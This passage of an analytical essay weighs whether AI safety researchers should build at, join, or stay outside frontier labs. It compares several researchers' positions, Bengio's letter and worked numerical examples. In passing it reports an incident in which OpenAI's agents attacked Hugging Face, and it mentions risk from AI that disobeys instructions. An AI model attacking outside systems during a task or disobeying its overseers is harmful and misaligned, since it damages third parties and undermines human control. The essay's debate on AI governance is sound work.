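| Will a lab keep its commitments? | Achievable ones | Doubtful if the cost is crippling | Not reliably, under competition | Leaders' actions don't match their words | Anthropic broke an important one |
| Does regulation need insiders? | It most easily copies what labs already do | Labs can help by sharing evidence | It needs political will, which needs openness | It probably won't come in time | Limits on computing power need no elaborate tests |
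| How much time is left? | Perhaps two years to the next danger thresholds | | A couple of years | Too little | The best time to pause has probably passed |
| Who is believed? | A leader who offers to stop | A leader who saves its warnings | Independent assessors | | |
| Can better outcomes justify building? | Other grounds could also justify a pause | No company should be able to impose this risk, but some people may work there | | No risk of catastrophe is acceptable | Broken promises matter in themselves |
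| **Strategy** | **Build** | **Join without endorsing** | **Evaluate from outside** | **Build a different kind of AI** | **Press for law or a halt** |

Some of the disagreement may come from timing. Carlsmith (2025), Karnofsky (early 2026) and Habryka (early 2026) wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, while Benton and Bengio wrote afterward.

Benton reports that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. He doesn't assert this himself, and he adds that things don't have to be this way.

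### Bengio's letter to people inside the labs

Bengio addresses his October 2026 letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He begins by admitting that he wrongly played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time, but he could no longer believe this after ChatGPT came out.

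He says he isn't judging people who stay. He grants that they have "real reasons to continue", above all their far greater information and resources for doing good than the public has. But he asks them to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity toward the brink. He thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship.

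Shortly after briefing the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents, Bengio compared the moment to 1946, when the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control. That plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave the Council speeches similar to Bengio's. He argued that their companies have nevertheless given safety research a low priority and kept pursuing recursive self-improvement, and that leaders who believed they had a choice would not act this way.

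He rejects two arguments for racing: that the United States must build such AI before China does, and that each company must build it before less moral rivals do. He rejects them because he thinks neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build it safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate enough in time, even though the companies ask them to. He quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who accept the race as inevitable and just try to make their own work as safe as possible.

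Finally, he offers readers LawZero as an alternative. It is not accountable to shareholders and has new funding from Canada and Germany, but it is short of time and people. He concludes that anyone who truly puts safety first should leave the frontier companies.

The letter is strongest on motivated reasoning, because Bengio describes a mistake he made himself and his readers have the same incentives to make it. It is weaker on replaceability. If nobody is prepared to build powerful AI safely, everyone should stop, but a researcher still needs to know what will happen if only the careful people stop. Bengio also concedes the best reason for staying without showing that LawZero could make better use of the same researcher. He has an interest in persuading readers because he is recruiting, though that doesn't make him wrong.

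Bengio has sought regulation despite his doubts about it. BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported in September that he wanted guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Nichols reported that, within a week of the letter, Bengio had also joined the scientists' call for an international regulator.

### Where people who mostly agree part ways

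Karnofsky and Benton both think that competition limits what one company can do and that governments lack the will to act. They disagree about how to create that will. Karnofsky wants labs to adopt safeguards that don't slow them down, so that lawmakers can require the same of everyone. Benton doubts that the public will support restraint while it can't see what is happening at the frontier. METR's work inside Anthropic partly tests whether Benton is right to put openness first. He is if officials respond to what evaluators find, but if they ignore it, lack of visibility wasn't the main obstacle.

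Carlsmith and Bengio agree that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Carlsmith describes the best plan he knows as getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem for us. They disagree mainly about what a safety researcher achieves inside a company. Carlsmith thinks some achieve enough to justify the job even at companies that do net harm, while Bengio thinks the race absorbs too much of their effort. This disagreement is about k and s, and internal records could help settle it, such as records of how often a safety team delayed a release and for how long.

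Karnofsky and Habryka both consider the old RSP's security goals unrealistic. Habryka says he told Anthropic employees for years that no company could protect its models from state hackers while keeping up its pace, and that they dismissed him. But he and Karnofsky disagree about what to ask of governments. Habryka writes that around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between asking for an immediate slowdown and for conditional promises, under which companies would stop if tests revealed certain dangers. Most of the field's resources went into conditional promises. Habryka now says, "If-then commitments are dead", and argues that governments have shown more interest in direct limits.

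That verdict is too strong. OpenAI tightened its security in August because its framework called for it, and three sets of laws now build on such frameworks, though they mostly require companies to publish and report, not to stop. The direct approach hasn't produced a lasting limit yet either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence outright, and Congress's response will test Habryka's view better than anything available when he wrote.

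### Three profiles

None of these five people has put numbers into the formula, so the table uses three invented people. Ana thinks the race will continue with or without her lab. Ruth expects binding law soon. Omar thinks rivals would make nearly all of a lab's progress anyway, but he doesn't trust labs. The table also adds a line for the risk from speeding up rivals, which replaceability doesn't reduce.

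| | Ana | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, norm-setting | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| s, safety research | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| p, better policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| k, kept commitments | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| a, harm from progress | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| r, replaceability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Risk from hastier rivals | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| o, lost outside work | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| **Left side** | **1.5** | **0.8** | **0.52** |
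| **Right side** | **1.0** | **2.0** | **0.8** |
| **Better choice** | **Build, by 0.5** | **Abstain, by 1.2** | **Abstain, by 0.28** |
| **Change that flips it** | r falls to 0.7 | Law is far off | k rises to 0.35 |

Ana should build unless she has overestimated replaceability. If r is 0.7, the harm from her lab's progress triples from 0.3 to 0.9 points. This raises the right side to 1.6, and abstaining is better by 0.1 points.

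One belief can reverse a result by changing several estimates at once. Changing Ruth's estimate of norm-setting or of outside work alone wouldn't reverse her result, but both estimates depend on her belief that law is coming soon. If it is far off, a lab's example has longer to matter, so n rises to 1.2, and campaigning achieves less, so o falls to 0.3. The two sides become 1.25 and 1.1, and building wins by 0.15.

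Omar wouldn't change his mind if someone proved that rivals would make all of the lab's progress without it, because the right side would fall only to 0.6, still more than the left side's 0.52. He would need evidence that the lab keeps its word. If that evidence raised k to 0.35, the left side would rise to 0.91 and exceed the right side by 0.11, which favors building.

The formula doesn't determine which outside work Ruth and Omar should do. Ruth should probably press for the law she expects. Omar might do more good as an evaluator, since he mainly worries that labs misbehave when nobody checks.

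### Beliefs that change one another's importance

As Ruth's case shows, norm-setting matters less when a law will soon require the same practice. But it can matter more if the law depends on a company trying the practice first. In a reply to Habryka, Evan Hubinger wrote that the case for policies like the RSP had always relied heavily on their becoming regulation. He thought this had become extremely unlikely, so he gave the policies less weight. A lab's example is therefore most valuable when a law is possible but not certain.

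Short timelines make mistakes about replaceability more serious. Suppose Ana learns that she has half as much time as she thought, which doubles a from 3 to 6. Building is still better if r is 0.9, but only by 0.2. The break-even value of r rises from about 0.73 to 0.87, so a smaller overestimate of r would now make building the wrong choice.

A credible warning does little good if nobody can act on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning has an 80 percent chance of persuading officials, that persuaded officials have a 10 percent chance of being able to act, and that action would remove 5 points of risk. The warning would lower expected risk by 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points. A warning half as likely to persuade officials would lower it by 1 point if they had a 50 percent chance of being able to act.

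Companies may also be unable to act. Benton points out that firms that jointly agreed to restrain themselves would risk prosecution or lawsuits under antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. A lawyer who drafts an antitrust exemption could make the next warning like Coxon's more useful without having to persuade anyone that AI is dangerous.

Beliefs about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith imagines a country that puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Going first lowers the risk by 10 points if the rival is rushing but raises it by 40 if the rival is waiting. If both countries see the risks this way, each should do what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch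 a stag only together. Leaders who announce that their rivals will certainly race may therefore help cause that race.

Carlsmith adds that the comparison fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush anyway. Karnofsky thinks some companies are like this, and said in February that he didn't see the race as a coordination problem. But Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic favored a pause if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms. That is a reasonable offer in a stag hunt, but it requires nothing of Anthropic until someone arranges the agreement.

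In the same essay, Carlsmith gives a reason to treat campaigning for national laws and campaigning for a global halt as different strategies. He is fairly pessimistic about laws that would restrain companies within one country, and more so about international agreements, because national governments can already set and enforce rules but no equivalent authority exists between countries. He also worries that creating one could concentrate too much power. Someone can therefore support strict American rules and still doubt that a worldwide halt is achievable or wise.

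### One person, four decisions

Suppose Ana now accepts that r was 0.7 when her lab was founded. By her own numbers, founding it was a mistake, though only by 0.1 points. That doesn't mean it should close now. If it closed today, rivals would hire most of its staff, so r might be 0.9 and o only 0.2. The right side would then be 0.7, well below 1.5, so continuing would be much better than closing.

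She might still want the lab to stop training frontier models. If it could keep its researchers together and give away their safety work, o might be 1.2, and r might be 0.8 because rivals would gain its customers but not its staff. The right side would then be 2.0, and stopping would beat continuing by 0.5 points.

A friend who asks Ana about taking a safety job there needs a different comparison, between doing her research inside the lab and doing it outside. If the research would remove 0.002 points of risk inside and 0.001 outside, the friend has a good reason to join, even though Ana thinks nobody should have founded the company. That reason disappears if the friend's presence wins the lab undeserved trust that does more than 0.001 points of harm.

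### Too many people in one place

Many people worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the talent in AI safety. Carlsmith lists several possible harms. Colleagues may start to think alike, people who hope to work there may hesitate to criticize the company, and some of its staff might be more useful elsewhere. A large part of the field would also go wrong if the company did.

Carlsmith calls this a real concern and thinks it should make people compare Anthropic carefully with nonprofits, governments and other companies. He replies that his own work, helping to design Claude's character, is notably better done at Anthropic, and that having many colleagues with similar aims has benefits. Otherwise, he says, he is mostly "biting the bullet" and adding to the concentration. His reply may well be right for him, but hundreds of people could each truthfully give a similar reason and together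 produce the concentration he worries about.

A field can reduce risk more by dividing its people between different places, even if everyone agrees on which place is best. Suppose the first 50 people to join a lab each remove 0.01 points of risk, while the next 50 find the best projects taken and remove 0.004 each. All 100 remove 0.7 points. If the second 50 instead evaluate models from outside the lab and remove 0.008 points each, the total is 0.9.

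Different kinds of work also make each other more useful. Evaluators need developers who will grant them access, and legislators can use what evaluators find. A pause gives technical researchers more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits July's employee statement on pacing with partly reuniting the companies, the effective altruists and the activists who want a pause.

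Outside work can become crowded too. Habryka complains that evaluation became the most popular and prestigious job in AI safety and displaced direct calls for a slowdown. A commenter replied in defense of METR, describing it as a neutral body that keeps asking how dangerous current AI is and tries to explain rather than persuade. Both can be right, since a field may need a trusted evaluator without needing most of its talent to do evaluations.

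People also disagree about how much one lab should do. In *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, a critic named Eli imagines a company that studies frontier models while preparing to stop. One commenter wanted the company to move most of its computing power and researchers to safety once a pause began. Another thought this asked too much, because people who have spent years scaling up models have the strongest incentives to resume scaling. On that view, the lab should help bring about the pause and leave most of the safety research to others.

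Eli also suggests an option between building and abstaining. A company could train and study only models about as capable as OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. It could repeat parts of their training with small changes to learn where a behavior comes from. His examples include most chatbots naming the octopus as their favorite animal. He guesses that this would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year and teach us most of what we want to know about how training shapes behavior.

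If a new lab adds more risk than it removes, a division of labor across the field doesn't justify building it.

### What should change each person's mind

Karnofsky expected in February that a company pausing alone would help its rivals recruit and raise money. He says a solo pause could become right, depending on the politics and on whether others would find the evidence of danger convincing. Anthropic's training delay is a small test of his view. If rivals delay their own training over the next few months, he should look more favorably on unilateral restraint. If they use the time to pull ahead, that would strengthen his case against pausing alone, but also the case against relying on a lab's example.

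Carlsmith thinks he would most likely leave Anthropic for better work elsewhere, and he would also see being kept from writing what he wants as a strong reason to go. He acknowledges an argument that most of the danger comes from AI that disobeys its instructions, however well written they are. Good evidence for this should push him toward research on making AI obey, wherever he can best do it. He should also reconsider staying if Anthropic opposed an enforceable pause that its main rivals had accepted.

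Benton should doubt his strategy if evaluators publish alarming findings and neither companies nor lawmakers respond within a year or so. He would have shown that independent checks are possible, but he wouldn't have changed anyone's incentives, and pushing for legislation would look better. He should also doubt it if companies keep withholding the most important evidence, as Anthropic did when it dropped a check on how it divides its computing power.

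Bengio tells safety researchers that they can't slow the race enough from inside. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety less than two weeks before his letter. If such decisions became common and lasted months, he should advise more people to stay. In *Introducing LawZero*, he also said that his organization would put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. That freedom matters less if LawZero's small models turn out no more honest than ordinary ones of the same size, or if they are more honest but no developer adopts the method.

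Habryka should reconsider if a government passes a law requiring companies to stop training when a model fails a danger test, and a company complies. That would make the conditional approach he has rejected viable again. He should also reconsider if direct limits keep failing even when the public is alarmed.

Eli, who criticizes Anthropic but has warmed to the idea behind it, says he would endorse a lab under three conditions. Its executives would say in most interviews that every company must pause near superintelligence if nobody can yet control it. It would tell new employees that it expects to pause and that their shares might then collapse. People with technical knowledge and no financial stake would decide when to pause. He doesn't require the lab to promise that it would stop today if everyone else did. Outsiders could see whether a lab met most of these conditions, so a lab that wanted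 its critics' support could start meeting them now.
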